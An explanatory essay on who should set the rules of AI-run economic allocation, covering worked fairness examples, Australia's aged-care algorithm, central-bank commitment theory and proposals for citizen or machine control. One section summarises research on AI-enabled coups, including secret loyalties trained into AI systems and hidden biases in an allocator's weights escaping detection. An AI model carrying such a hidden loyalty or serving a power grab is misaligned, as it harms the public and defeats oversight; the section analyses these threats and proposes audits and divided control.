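# Who Decides the Rules of an AI-Run Economy: Citizen Control, Vetoes and the Case for Insulation

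## Allocation rules and the people who could set them

In an AI-run economic system, software, rather than an official or a market, allocates something scarce, such as money, hospital beds, school places or kidneys. The most ambitious proposals would have it allocate a country's whole output. People either write the software's rules or choose the goals and data from which a machine derives them. Who those people should be is a political question, and the answers range from giving citizens a say in every revision to locking the rules so that nobody can change them.

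Parts of the question predate computers. From the 1930s, Soviet officials planned a national economy by balancing lists of available materials against output targets. Some economists think modern computers remove the arithmetic obstacle those planners faced, but critics in the long-running socialist calculation debate doubt that arithmetic was ever the main obstacle.

### What exists in late 2026

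No government has put an AI system in charge of a national economy. The systems in use each handle one benefit or one kind of good. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 research papers that applied algorithms to such tasks. Of these, 71% concerned healthcare, most often scheduling patients and operating theatres, and the rest dealt with disaster relief, organ transplants, homelessness and welfare. One of the few welfare papers concerned a cash-transfer programme in Togo during the Covid-19 pandemic. The programme prioritised the poorest people using a model trained on survey data to recognise signs of poverty in mobile-phone records.

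Australia runs a system of this type across the whole country. Since November 2025 an algorithm has set how much support older people receive for care at home (*Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Orange City Life). An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then assigns one of eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year (*Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, Hindustan Times). More than 390,000 people were on ongoing packages at the end of June 2026 (*Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, Head Topics). The national audit office calls the software a rules-based algorithm, which means that it applies fixed instructions and does not learn (*Aged care single assessment system*, ANAO). Much of what newspapers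 call government by AI works this way, and the question of who wrote the instructions applies whether or not the software learns.

Albania's virtual minister has a more limited role than its title suggests. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as minister for public procurement, but he also said that his government was not delegating final decisions to it, as El País reported in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, describes a new procurement model in which technology supports every step and people make the decisions. In the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister described AI in procurement as an aim for the following autumn. Diella told parliament from a screen that it had no relatives to favour,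 but El País reported that prosecutors had placed the two heads of the state agency that built it under house arrest in a corruption case that includes alleged bid-rigging.

Economies made up entirely of AI agents exist only as experiments. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) placed agents built on language models in an artificial world and varied its conditions. Without production, the agents talked and governed a common provision but made no substantive transfers to one another. The economic relations that did appear followed the rights and constraints that the environment enforced, which someone had to set.

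### The parts of a rule

An allocator is a system, human or machine, that decides who gets which share of something scarce. It follows an allocation rule, which turns information about people and resources into shares. When the allocator is a program, the rule often contains an objective function, the quantity that the program must maximize, or minimize if it is a cost or a delay. The objective function is subject to constraints, which are limits that the allocator may not break, whatever it would gain by doing so.

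Setting an allocation rule already involves choosing which quantity to optimize and which to limit. Esnaashari and colleagues give the example of hospital beds in a pandemic. A hospital can take its beds as fixed and look for the allocation with the shortest average wait. Or it can cap the average wait and look for the smallest number of beds that keeps within the cap, as one model for a hospital in Wuhan did. Both versions use the same two quantities, but the Wuhan version only assures patients that the average wait will stay within the cap, and any further improvement goes into saving beds.

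### Twelve units and two towns

Suppose a regional authority has twelve units of something, such as nurses or tonnes of fuel, to share between two towns. Each unit yields a benefit of 3 in town A and 1 in town B, on a scale that everybody accepts.

| Rule | Units to A and B | Benefits in A and B | Total benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 12 and 0 | 36 and 0 | 36 |
| Equal units | 6 and 6 | 18 and 6 | 24 |
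| Equal benefits | 3 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 18 |

Each split is the right answer to a different instruction, and none of the instructions is unusual. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) lists the measures of social welfare that designers usually borrow from economics. The utilitarian measure adds up the benefits, and here it gives A all 12 units. The Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, raises the benefit of the worst-off party as high as possible. It gives each town a benefit of 9, because moving a unit in either direction would leave one town below 9. The Nash measure, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the benefits together. If A receives *a* units, the product is 3*a* × (12 − *a*), which peaks at *a* = 6. The product is 108 for equal units, 81 for equal benefits and 0 for the largest total.

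Researchers call the loss from choosing a fairer split the price of fairness. In this case, dividing the units equally loses a third of the possible total, and equalising the benefits loses half. A computer can calculate this loss for millions of towns and thousands of goods, but whether a fairer split is worth the loss is a value judgement that more computing power can't settle. A machine could poll the residents, but somebody must first decide whose answers count and how to add them up.

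People who favour the largest total have a good reply when benefits can move between the towns, as money can. A can take all twelve units, produce 36 and hand over half, which leaves each town with 18, twice what the equal-benefits rule would have given it. But the benefit of a kidney or a night in a hospital bed can't be handed over in this way. Even when the benefit is money, the reply depends on a further rule that obliges A to pay, and somebody has to set and enforce that rule.

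### Where people can intervene

Anyone who wants a different split can act at several points, and they are far from equal in reach.

| Point of intervention | What a change does in the two-town case |
|---|---|
| Objective | Replacing "largest total" with "equal benefits" cuts A from twelve units to three. |
| Constraints | A floor of two units per town turns the largest-total split into 10 and 2, with benefits of 30 and 2. |
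| Weights | Counting one benefit in B as worth slightly more than three in A sends all twelve units to B. |
| Input data | If a new survey puts A's yield at 2 and not 3, the equal-benefits split moves from 3 and 9 to 4 and 8. |
| Single decisions | An official moves one unit from A to B after the calculation. |
| Off-switch | Somebody stops the system, and last year's split stays in force. |
| Procedure for changing rules | The towns agree that only a joint vote can alter the objective. |

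Weights can matter as much as the objective, even though they look the most technical. Under the largest-total rule, raising the weight on B's benefits from 1 to 2.9 doesn't change the allocation. At 3 every split scores the same, and at 3.1 town B gets everything. Whoever controls the weight can reverse the outcome without changing the stated goal.

In the Australian scheme, different people control these points. Experts supplied the basis for the weights by estimating how much support a person with given answers would need, according to the Hindustan Times article. Assessors control the input data. A human official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision in a single case but must follow the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe, according to an internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).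 Assessors cannot replace the automated result on eligibility, funding or priority even when they judge it clinically wrong, Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports. They could have had this power, but a Senate inquiry heard that the government removed it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

Assessors' power to override the software was removed to keep decisions consistent across thousands of cases. That is a serious reason, since two assessors can reach different answers about the same person. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal watchdog for public administration, concluded in October 2026 that the scheme had produced unfair outcomes, and asked for a change in the law so that assessors could override the result. A Senate committee has since asked for the same change. Neither demand proves that assessors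 would be right more often than the software, because the Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, as Social Mag points out. In the meantime, the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Removing one point where people can influence the result tends to put pressure on the others. An assessor who cannot change the result directly can still influence it through the answers they enter. Applicants can also influence it through the information they give, and Das cites reports from homelessness services in Los Angeles of people misstating their circumstances to get a more favourable score. He treats the incentives a system creates as a separate design question, alongside the definition of a good outcome, the prediction of outcomes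 and the optimisation.

### Local justice

Public institutions allocated scarce goods long before anyone wrote an objective function, and often they did not maximise a total. *Local Justice* (1992), by the political philosopher Jon Elster, describes how transplant bodies, draft boards and schools each settled on their own principles, including need, merit, place in a queue and lottery. Elster calls this local justice because the ethics of one setting need not carry over to another.

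Das restates the principles that depend on the individual so that a program can apply them, using *w* for a person's level of welfare. Allocation by need gives the resource to whoever has the lowest *w* beforehand, which is roughly how most American homelessness services work and how transplant systems rank patients for organs from dead donors. Allocation by best outcome gives it to whoever will have the highest *w* afterwards. A selective public school does this when it admits pupils who are already far ahead, even if they then gain little from attending. Allocation by greatest gain gives it to whoever will improve most, as in battlefield triage, where doctors pass over those who will recover anyway and those they cannot save.

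An allocator could choose three different people from the same short list, depending on the principle it followed. Suppose treatment would take one patient from 1 to 2, another from 4 to 8 and a third from 8 to 9. The allocator would treat the first patient on the principle of need, the second on greatest gain and the third on best outcome. The two-town figures record only gains. An allocator could use them to choose A on the greatest-gain principle, but could not apply a principle of need, because they don't show which town was poorer to begin with.

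Institutions have reasons for their choices that a designer can easily miss. Transplant systems commonly put the sickest first, although treating healthier patients earlier might save more life overall. Das explains this by the harm that follows when people feel society could abandon them. The transplant papers that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed most often aimed for the best outcome instead, but they made up only about 9% of the 75 papers in the review, too few to prove much about the field. Only about a third of all 75 papers discussed the ethics of their chosen goal, and in the rest the designer set the rule without arguing for it.

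Local human choice is still not safe. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee decided who would receive dialysis, and it relied heavily on judgements of social worth that reflected economic status and its members' own values. Das uses the case to warn against learning an objective from human preferences without checking them. The case is also some reason to want a rule that nobody can bend.

The difficulty is greater for an economy-wide allocator. With one objective function, it would have to distribute kidneys, school places and fuel to optimize the same quantity, and the differences that Elster found would disappear. But if each institution follows its own principle, a series of locally just decisions can add up to a serious problem for one group, which may lose every time for a different and defensible reason.

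### Five roles for citizens

The points of intervention show where a person can act. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power the person has there, called the Democracy Levels framework. The framework was designed for decisions about AI itself, with rules on how AI systems may persuade people as the worked example, but it fits an allocation rule with little adjustment. The scale starts from a unilateral authority, a body that can decide within its field without meaningful checks. It then counts how many of five roles have passed from that body to a democratic process: informing, specifying options, deciding, initiating and metagovernance (deciding how to make decisions).

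Take the authority that splits the twelve units. At level 0 it picks the rule alone.

- At level 1 citizens inform. A panel of residents, chosen by lot (a method called sortition), recommends more weight for town B, and the authority makes of that what it likes.
- At level 2 they specify. The panel writes a rule that is ready to run, such as "largest total, but at least three units for each town". The rule takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria it fixed in advance.
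- At level 3 they decide. The authority has no veto and can refuse only a rule that is infeasible, for instance because it is illegal.
- At level 4 the process starts by itself. A new panel meets whenever benefits in one town fall below half of those in the other, so the authority cannot avoid the question by never asking it.
- At level 5 citizens hold metagovernance. Bodies that check one another decide when panels meet, how to choose their members and who may change the rules.

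One allocator can sit at several levels at once. Citizens might have the final word on constraints but only an advisory voice on weights, and a binding decision can expire after two years. Ovadya and colleagues also separate the amount of power from the quality of the process that holds it. They judge quality by tests such as whether participants are representative and informed, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. The distinction matters in the example of the two towns. If A has four times as many residents as B, a panel that mirrors the population will have a large majority from A, and at level 3 it could lawfully leave B with nothing. The framework fits least well where an elected parliament sets the rule, as in Australia, because a parliament is hardly a unilateral authority in the ordinary sense, yet the people subject to the rule may have had no say in its details.

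### Four positions

There are four broad positions on who should set the rules. Supporters of insulation want to protect the allocation rule from human interference, but they disagree about whether that means stopping unlawful tampering, keeping politicians out of daily decisions or permanently ruling out any change. Supporters of delegation want citizens to set the goals and limits and the AI to choose the means. Supporters of continuing participation want workers, consumers and residents to propose the economic plan themselves and revise it over repeated rounds. Opponents of a single allocator think no one system should do all the allocation, whoever writes its rules, and would leave it to many separate decision-makers.

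## The case for protecting the system from human interference

Supporters of insulation start with the failings of the people who would otherwise be in charge. Officials take bribes, politicians spend with the next election in mind, and voters often know little about the questions put to them. An allocator that none of these groups could influence would apply the same rule whether or not an election was near.

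Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defends a moderate form of this view for central banks. He told the journalist Justin Fox in *A Central Banker's Plea for Less Power* (2018) that unelected officials can stick to low inflation for years, whereas even a committed politician has "a need to deliver for the electors in the short run". *Autonomics* (Munro and McLachlan, 2015) goes much further. It proposes an automated global economy and approvingly quotes the monetary reformer E. C. Riegel, who wanted to "take the money power out of politics".

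### Three degrees of insulation

These proposals ask for different kinds of protection. Take again the authority that splits twelve units between towns A and B.

| Degree | What it prevents | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistance | A hacker or a clerk secretly changes the rule or the result | Anyone with lawful authority, including a minister, can change either |
| Independence | A minister orders today's units moved from B to A | Parliament can pass a law that changes the objective |
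| Irrevocability | Anybody changes the rule, by any procedure | Obey the rule or abandon the system |

Almost everyone wants tamper-resistance, even people who would like citizens to revise the rule every month, because a vote means little if a clerk can change how its result is carried out. Independence is more contentious and comes in degrees. Tucker's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* distinguishes between insulation from the elected executive, which comes from officials' job security and control over their own instruments, and insulation from the legislature. Irrevocability has many defenders among software designers but few among people who study government.

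Arguments for one degree of insulation are often used to support another. For example, the risk of bribed officials is a reason to make a rule tamper-resistant, but it can be used to argue that no parliament should be able to change the rule. The best argument for insulation comes from monetary economics. It is an argument for binding promises, and it applies even if no one is corrupt.

### Why a well-meaning policymaker breaks promises

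*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) found that a government that always does what is best in the circumstances ends up with a worse result than one that follows a fixed rule. This was true even though the paper assumed that everybody agreed on the goal and that the government knew the effects of its actions.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they also know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will make sense. So they build, and the government protects them. Each of the government's decisions is reasonable at the time, but the result is the one it wanted to avoid. The policymakers in this argument have no way to bind their successors, though Kydland and Prescott stressed that they are not "stupid or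 evil", or even short-sighted.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem into a formula. A policymaker chooses the inflation rate π after the public has formed an expectation, πᵉ, and tries to make this loss as small as possible:

½*a*π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm done by inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of having more inflation than people expected, for instance lower unemployment or a fall in the real value of government debt. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how much the harm and the benefit matter.

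Once people have set their expectations, a little more inflation adds *a*π to the harm and *b* to the benefit. The policymaker therefore raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*, which is 3 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. But the public can do the same calculation and will expect 3, so nobody is surprised, the benefit disappears and the loss is ½ × 9 = 4.5. If the policymaker could make a binding promise of zero inflation, people would expect zero and get it, and the loss would be 0.

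An unenforced promise wouldn't work. If people believed it, the policymaker could still choose inflation of 3 and end up with 4.5 − 9 = −4.5, which is a gain. People can see that temptation, so they wouldn't believe the promise.

Barro and Gordon then ask whether concern for reputation could replace a binding rule. In their main case, a policymaker who breaks a promise loses the public's trust for one period. How well this works depends on *q*, the weight the policymaker gives to the next period compared with this one. The lowest inflation rate people will believe is (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). This is about 0.16, close to the ideal, when *q* = 0.9, but it rises to 1, with a loss of 0.5, when *q* = 0.5. A longer loss of trust would deter cheating more strongly, though Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to determine how long it would last. Elections matter here because a politician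 who may lose office next year has reason to put a low weight on the future.

### From inflation to the allocation of goods

The same trap can appear when an authority shares out goods. Suppose it has twelve units to divide, each still worth 3 in town A and 1 in town B. B's residents could build a reservoir worth 20 to A, but they would lose 5 by building it. The authority wants the largest total benefit, so it would normally give A everything, but it offers B six units in return for the reservoir.

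If the authority keeps its word, B gains a net 1, since its six units are worth more than the reservoir cost. But once the reservoir exists, the authority can do better by sending all twelve units to A. B's residents foresee this, so they don't build the reservoir.

| Situation | Loss in the inflation model | Total benefit in the reservoir case |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the promise and the authority breaks it | −4.5 | 51 |
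| A binding promise | 0 | 39 |
| No binding promise, and people expect the worst | 4.5 | 36 |

Elections make it more tempting for a government to break long-term promises. A government that has promised a ten-year rail programme can divert the money to something voters will notice before polling day, and firms that expect this won't build factories along the route. Kydland and Prescott suspected a similar problem in the oil industry of the 1970s, with investors holding back from new sources because they expected price controls.

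But the problem in the reservoir case arises without an election or a bad official, and replacing the authority with a machine would not solve it. A program that recalculated every morning which split gave the largest total would break the promise as soon as the reservoir was finished. Kydland and Prescott were criticizing a procedure of this kind, optimal control theory, which other economists wanted to use for planning. It is a mathematical method for choosing the best action at each moment. They simulated a government that used it to adjust an investment tax credit, re-estimated how firms behaved, and adjusted the credit again. In one simulation, the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, it never settled, and the swings in the economy grew with each round.

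Automation alone does not ensure that promises are kept. Preventing people from interfering with the machine protects B only if the machine is constrained to keep the promise. An insulated allocator that is free to choose its means can be as unreliable as a minister.

The comparison with inflation has a more basic flaw. Barro and Gordon's policymaker has the preferences of a "representative" private agent, so everybody in effect wants the same thing. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this made Kydland and Prescott's result surprising, since the problem arises even among identical households. This shared preference also limits what the result can justify. Everyone in the model prefers the binding promise to the outcome without it, but A and B disagree about how to split twelve units, and no promise will make them agree. If a new government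 takes units from A and gives them to B, it may be cheating people who relied on the old rule, or it may be doing what voters elected it to do after they changed their minds about fairness. A model with one agreed goal cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

Kydland and Prescott offer one example with opposed groups. A majority of workers might sensibly adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because secure owners save more and the extra capital raises wages. This is a good reason for a majority to limit itself when it gains from the limit, but it doesn't support a limit that somebody else imposes.

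### Bribes, voters and speed

Corruption is a simpler reason to keep people out. If an official can change a decision, somebody can bribe the official to change it, and Albania's government presented its virtual minister partly as an answer to this. People can also influence officials lawfully, by lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each stand to lose a little. A hospital supplier will spend months arguing over one weight in a formula that most patients have never heard of, but has no reason to do so if nobody can adjust the weight.

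Bribery and lobbying are pointless only once a rule is in place. Somebody has to write the rule first, and lobbyists gain more from influencing it if it is permanent. A subsidy of £1 million a year is worth £1 million to a company that must win it again every year. If the subsidy lasts for ever and money earns 5 per cent, it is worth about £20 million at the outset. Corruption and lobbying are therefore good reasons to make the system tamper-resistant and to keep officials out of single cases, but they are reasons against making its rules irrevocable, unless the people who wrote the rules were immune to both.

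Some supporters of insulation worry more about the mistakes of honest voters. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the public's mistakes about economics don't cancel out, because people tend to err in the same direction, for example by underrating the benefits of foreign trade. The philosopher Jason Brennan went further in *Against Democracy* (2016), defending more political power for better-informed people. Both arguments have some force on questions that experts are more likely to answer correctly. An economist can work out the price of fairness for the two towns, but has no special knowledge of whether equality is worth it. Caplan's argument also doesn't lead naturally to a central allocator, since he would leave more decisions to markets.

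Speed is one reason for insulation, and it has become a stronger one as software has improved. A system that balances an electricity grid or reroutes medicines in an epidemic may have to act before a committee could meet. Requiring a human signature on every decision would either slow the system down or lead officials to sign without reading. That is a convincing case for leaving people out of individual decisions where delay is harmful. But the system's objective might not need to change for years, so there is time to debate it. Speed also makes mistakes spread faster, which is a reason to let somebody stop the system quickly.

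### Seizure by a small group

The most serious argument for protecting the system is that a group could take control of it and use it against everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could make this easier. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems can do that work, coup leaders need fewer people to cooperate.

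Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the institution they lead. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve the public. Or a few people could have access to abilities, such as hacking or strategic planning, that nobody else can match.

An allocator for a whole economy would be an obvious target for anyone seeking power. Whoever controlled it could cut off fuel to a rebellious city or stop the wages of striking workers without sending soldiers, and citizens might by then have lost much of the leverage that once made rulers listen to them. A secret loyalty would be particularly hard to detect in such a system, because a small bias in a weight could favour one group for years while every published result looked like the ordinary output of the rule.

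The danger from outside the government has probably grown as well. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI models that can hack, such as Anthropic's Mythos, let small groups attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise, so fewer people are needed to cause political disruption at a well-chosen moment. The post predicts that similar abilities will spread to competing companies and eventually to openly available models. This is a forecast about coups, not a measurement of them, but an economy that runs on one piece of software would clearly have more to lose from such an attack.

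This is a strong argument for making the system resistant to tampering, and a good one for preventing any single minister or executive from redirecting it. Supporters of irrevocability go further and argue that nobody should be able to change the rule, because then a usurper would gain nothing by seizing the ministry.

That works only if the software is sound and free of hidden loyalties when it is locked. If somebody has already hidden a loyalty in it, locking it protects that loyalty. If engineers later discover a flaw that lets attackers in, they can't fix it in a strictly unchangeable system, but if the system allows repairs, anybody who can install one could also install a different rule. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies that divide control among people rather than abolish it, including auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, setting rules for how institutions may use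 them, and giving several bodies access to powerful systems so that each can check the others.

### Removing human discretion altogether

Some writers want to abolish human decision-making in the economy. The best-known design is the resource-based economy of Jacque Fresco, an American designer who founded the Venus Project to promote it and described it in books such as *The Best That Money Can't Buy* (2002). Fresco wanted to do away with money, credit and barter and to treat the Earth's resources as the common heritage of everyone. Sensors would track what farms, factories and warehouses held, and computers would use that data to match production to people's needs. The Venus Project says that no one would make the decisions, because society would arrive at them by applying the scientific method to information about its resources.

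Scientists can calculate how much timber a forest can supply each year without shrinking, but not whether to use it for houses in A or a school in B. Fresco replied that automation would produce so much that these conflicts would mostly disappear. That is plausible for some goods, such as clothes or recorded music, but much less so for donor kidneys, homes on a particular beach or an hour with a particular surgeon, and these are the cases in which people most need an allocation rule. Someone also has to decide what counts as a need before anyone can calculate how to meet it.

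The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" around 2000 as a description and partly as a warning. He argued that software controls what people can do online much as laws do, so citizens ought to care about who writes it and which values it contains. Supporters of blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls, later turned the description into a principle. In their view, users agree to whatever a program does, and no court or majority should reverse it. The dispute over The DAO, a blockchain fund, tested this principle in 2016. The principle protects users against an official who wants to rewrite a contract after the fact. But it also treats a programming error as part of the agreement and leaves out Lessig's concern about who writes the code.

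The most detailed proposals concern money. Milton Friedman, the American economist, wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate each year, and his reason differed from the commitment argument. As Kydland and Prescott note, he thought policymakers knew too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects to be trusted with fine adjustments. He was also sceptical of independent experts. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, opens with Friedman asking in 1964 whether there should be a "truly 'independent' monetary authority", a fourth branch of government. Friedman preferred a rule made by the legislature, which the legislature could therefore change. Bitcoin's rule is closer to irrevocable. Its software limits the total to 21 million coins, though that limit would change if its users agreed to run different software.

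Munro and McLachlan's *Autonomics* extends the idea from money to the whole economy. In their network, a buyer would issue new money when paying for labour, and the seller would back it with the product. Each exchange would follow a contract, and the network would arrange all contracts by purpose in a single structure with only one contract of each type. People would earn trust by completing transactions reliably, and the accumulated contracts would serve as the memory of a global AI. Governments and banks would no longer control money, but participants would still have to agree on contracts and decide whom to trust, and someone would have to decide which purposes deserved a contract. Munro and McLachlan list economic modelling and a technical proof of concept among their next steps, so they had not yet shown that the network would work.

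### Independence over goals and over instruments

Debelle writes in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* that central bank independence was "all the rage" by 1994. That year, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, he and Stanley Fischer drew a distinction that helps to sort out most of the proposals above. A bank has goal independence if it can choose its own final aims, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices, and instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its aims. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its goals were set out in an agreement with the government. The American Federal Reserve had a good deal of both, because its mandate was vague. A bank told to make the money supply grow at a certain rate would have neither.

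An allocator can have the same combinations of instrument and goal independence. The algorithm that sets funding for home care in Australia has neither, because it applies fixed instructions. A machine that could choose any split with the largest total benefit would have instrument independence. A machine that could change its objective from total benefit to equality would have goal independence. Its designers would also have goal independence if nobody else could change the objective they had written.

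Debelle and Fischer conclude that the economic theories don't support goal independence. The commitment argument supports making a bank keep to a goal, but not letting it choose the goal. They also note that Barro and Gordon's model doesn't strictly require an independent bank. If the best policy is a fixed rule, a society needs only "a technical institute to implement the rule". An AI allocator could be that institute. Others think a well-designed institution can replace the rule. Tucker quotes the economist Lawrence Summers, who said in 1991 that institutions can "do the work of rules" and that societies should avoid monetary rules.

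*Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023) sets three conditions for when a democracy may hand power to people it can't vote out. The public's preferences about the purpose must be broadly settled, a condition on which Tucker contrasts financial stability with environmental policy. There must be a real commitment problem, as there is with inflation. And the agency must not make big choices about distribution or high-level values, which leaves matters such as tax and social security to politicians. If a task meets these conditions, Tucker argues, the legislature should set a clear objective after public debate, and outsiders should be able to monitor whether the agency achieves it.

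He admits that caution sacrifices some welfare when politicians keep control of a task that meets the conditions for delegation. But delegating a task that doesn't meet them creates a legitimacy problem that no improvement in procedure can fix.

A machine that schedules operating theatres under an agreed limit on waiting times might pass this test, but an allocator for the whole economy would fail it, because its whole job is distribution. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, explains that when a legislature gives an agency conflicting goals with large effects on who gets what, it "merely relocates" the choice. The review adds that overseers who think the agency is failing should have to object publicly.

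Independence in Tucker's sense is also much weaker than people who want the system left alone take it to be. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains that other parts of government can't reverse an independent agency's decisions within its remit. A minister who dislikes this month's interest rate can't change it, for example, but a parliament can rewrite the law that sets the agency's remit.

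### Rules that nobody can correct

An irrevocable rule makes its writers' mistakes permanent. They may have been wrong about the facts, for example by valuing a unit in B at 1 when it was always worth 4. They may also have failed to write what they meant, or meant something that later generations find appalling. If engineers in the 1960s had turned the Seattle dialysis committee's views on social worth into a permanent program, hospitals would still be using them to decide who lived. Kydland and Prescott did not claim to know the right rule for all time, and called the structures they studied "far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations."

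Barro and Gordon's own model shows how harmful rigidity can be. Suppose that the benefit of surprise inflation, *b*, is 1 in nine years out of ten and 21 in the tenth, which is a year of war or financial crisis. The average is still 3, and *a* is still 1. A rule of zero inflation in every year gives a loss of 0, as before. A policymaker who can choose inflation freely each year now does better, with an average loss of −13.5, because the large benefit of acting in the crisis outweighs the harm from distrust in ordinary years. The best result, −18, comes from a rule that sets in advance how policy will respond to a crisis. Commitment is therefore still best if the people who wrote the rule foresaw the crisis and provided for it, but if they didn't, the unchangeable rule gives the worst result of the three.

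Supporters of irrevocability can rightly reply that an amendable rule is only as safe as the people who may amend it. But there are many options between a rule that a minister can change overnight and one that nobody can ever change. Kydland and Prescott, for example, proposed that a legislature pass simple rules, so that everybody could see when a policymaker broke them, and that changes take effect only after two years.

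Delay works because it removes most of the gain from breaking a promise. A government that must announce higher inflation two years ahead surprises almost nobody. For allocation, the delay has to be long enough for the investor to recover its cost. Suppose B's six units arrive over three years, two a year, and the authority announces a rule change as soon as the reservoir is finished. With a two-year delay, B can count on only four units, which don't cover its cost of 5, so it won't build. With a three-year delay, it can count on all six, so it will. But the same delay also keeps a mistaken rule in force for three years.

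A long delay is most dangerous in an emergency, and Kydland and Prescott would have allowed faster changes then. But a government that wants to escape its promises can declare an emergency. Debelle and Fischer describe a possible answer from the economist Susanne Lohmann, who studied a central bank that cares more about inflation than the public does. In her model, the government can overrule the bank only by accepting some burden. It never overrules the bank, because the bank knows about the threat and responds more strongly to large shocks than it otherwise would. Society ends up better off than if the government had no such power. For an allocator, the burden might be winning a two-thirds vote, or publicly stating reasons and then facing an early election. A program won't respond to a threat as a banker does unless somebody designs it to, so people might actually have to use the override.

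Some limits may deserve to be permanent. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its guarantee of human dignity or abolish democracy. Its drafters had seen parliament vote away its own powers in 1933. The clause protects people from their rulers and keeps later elections meaningful, but it leaves taxes, pensions and hospital budgets to each new parliament.

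## The case for citizens setting the goals and machines finding the means

Supporters of delegation would let citizens decide what an economy should achieve, and within what limits. An AI system would work out how much steel, how many nurses or which taxes that would take. In central-bank terms, the system would have instrument independence but not goal independence. Most adults can say whether they would accept more expensive fuel for cleaner air, but nobody can trace how a fuel price affects millions of products. A powerful enough computer might be able to, but it would have no authority to decide how much cleaner air is worth.

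### Three versions of Max

In *Max* (2020), Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explores how this might work by imagining an AI system called Max that runs a country's economy. He assumes unlimited computing power, which sets aside the old dispute about whether a planner could do the arithmetic, but he doesn't assume that Max can obtain all the data it needs. In his scenario, people still choose what to buy, goods are scarce, and firms employ some human workers.

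The simplest version, Quantity Max, tells every firm which materials it will receive and how much it must produce. The totals always match, but Parson rejects this version because of managers' incentives. Suppose Max orders a factory to make 1,000 coats and sends the cloth. The manager can use less cloth in each coat, sell the rest and report that the factory has met its target. If Max specifies the amount of cloth, the manager can save on the stitching instead. Tighter instructions reduce the problem, but they also limit the manager's freedom to use judgement, which was the reason for having a manager. Some of the problem remains as long as managers know and decide things that Max can't observe, and faster computers don't remove it. Parson also objects that dictating production, and possibly where people work, would violate their liberty.

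Price Max sets the price of everything but lets firms decide what to make and how. Firms keep much of their profit, so managers lose money when they waste cloth and can earn more by making a better coat. This reduces but does not eliminate the incentive problem. But Price Max needs the information that buyers and sellers reveal when they bargain, which the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no central planner could collect. Even if Max got everything right, many of its prices would be close to those of a competitive market, and the state would have to suppress black markets to enforce them.

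Pigovian Max avoids much of that work. The name comes from Arthur Pigou, an English economist who proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders. Buyers and sellers would agree on a price as they do now, and Max would add a tax if the sale harms other people or a subsidy if it benefits them. Max would also tax away the extra profit that firms make when they face little competition. Parson prefers this version because it could keep the information and much of the freedom that markets provide while correcting their best-known failures.

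### A tax on fertiliser

Suppose a bag of fertiliser costs £40 to make, and competition keeps the price at £40. A bag would add £55 to one farmer's income and £50 to another's, so both buy one. But the runoff from each bag does £12 of damage to a fishery. The first farmer's purchase produces a net benefit of £3 (55 − 40 − 12), while the second's produces a net loss of £2.

Pigovian Max adds £12 to the price. The first farmer still buys at £52 but the other doesn't, and total net benefit rises from £1 to £3. Max doesn't need to estimate what either farmer would earn from the fertiliser, because the farmers work that out themselves. It only needs an estimate of the damage, but who buys depends on that estimate.

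| Estimated damage per bag | Price with tax | Who buys |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | £48 | Both farmers |
| £12 | £52 | The first farmer |
| £16 | £56 | Neither |

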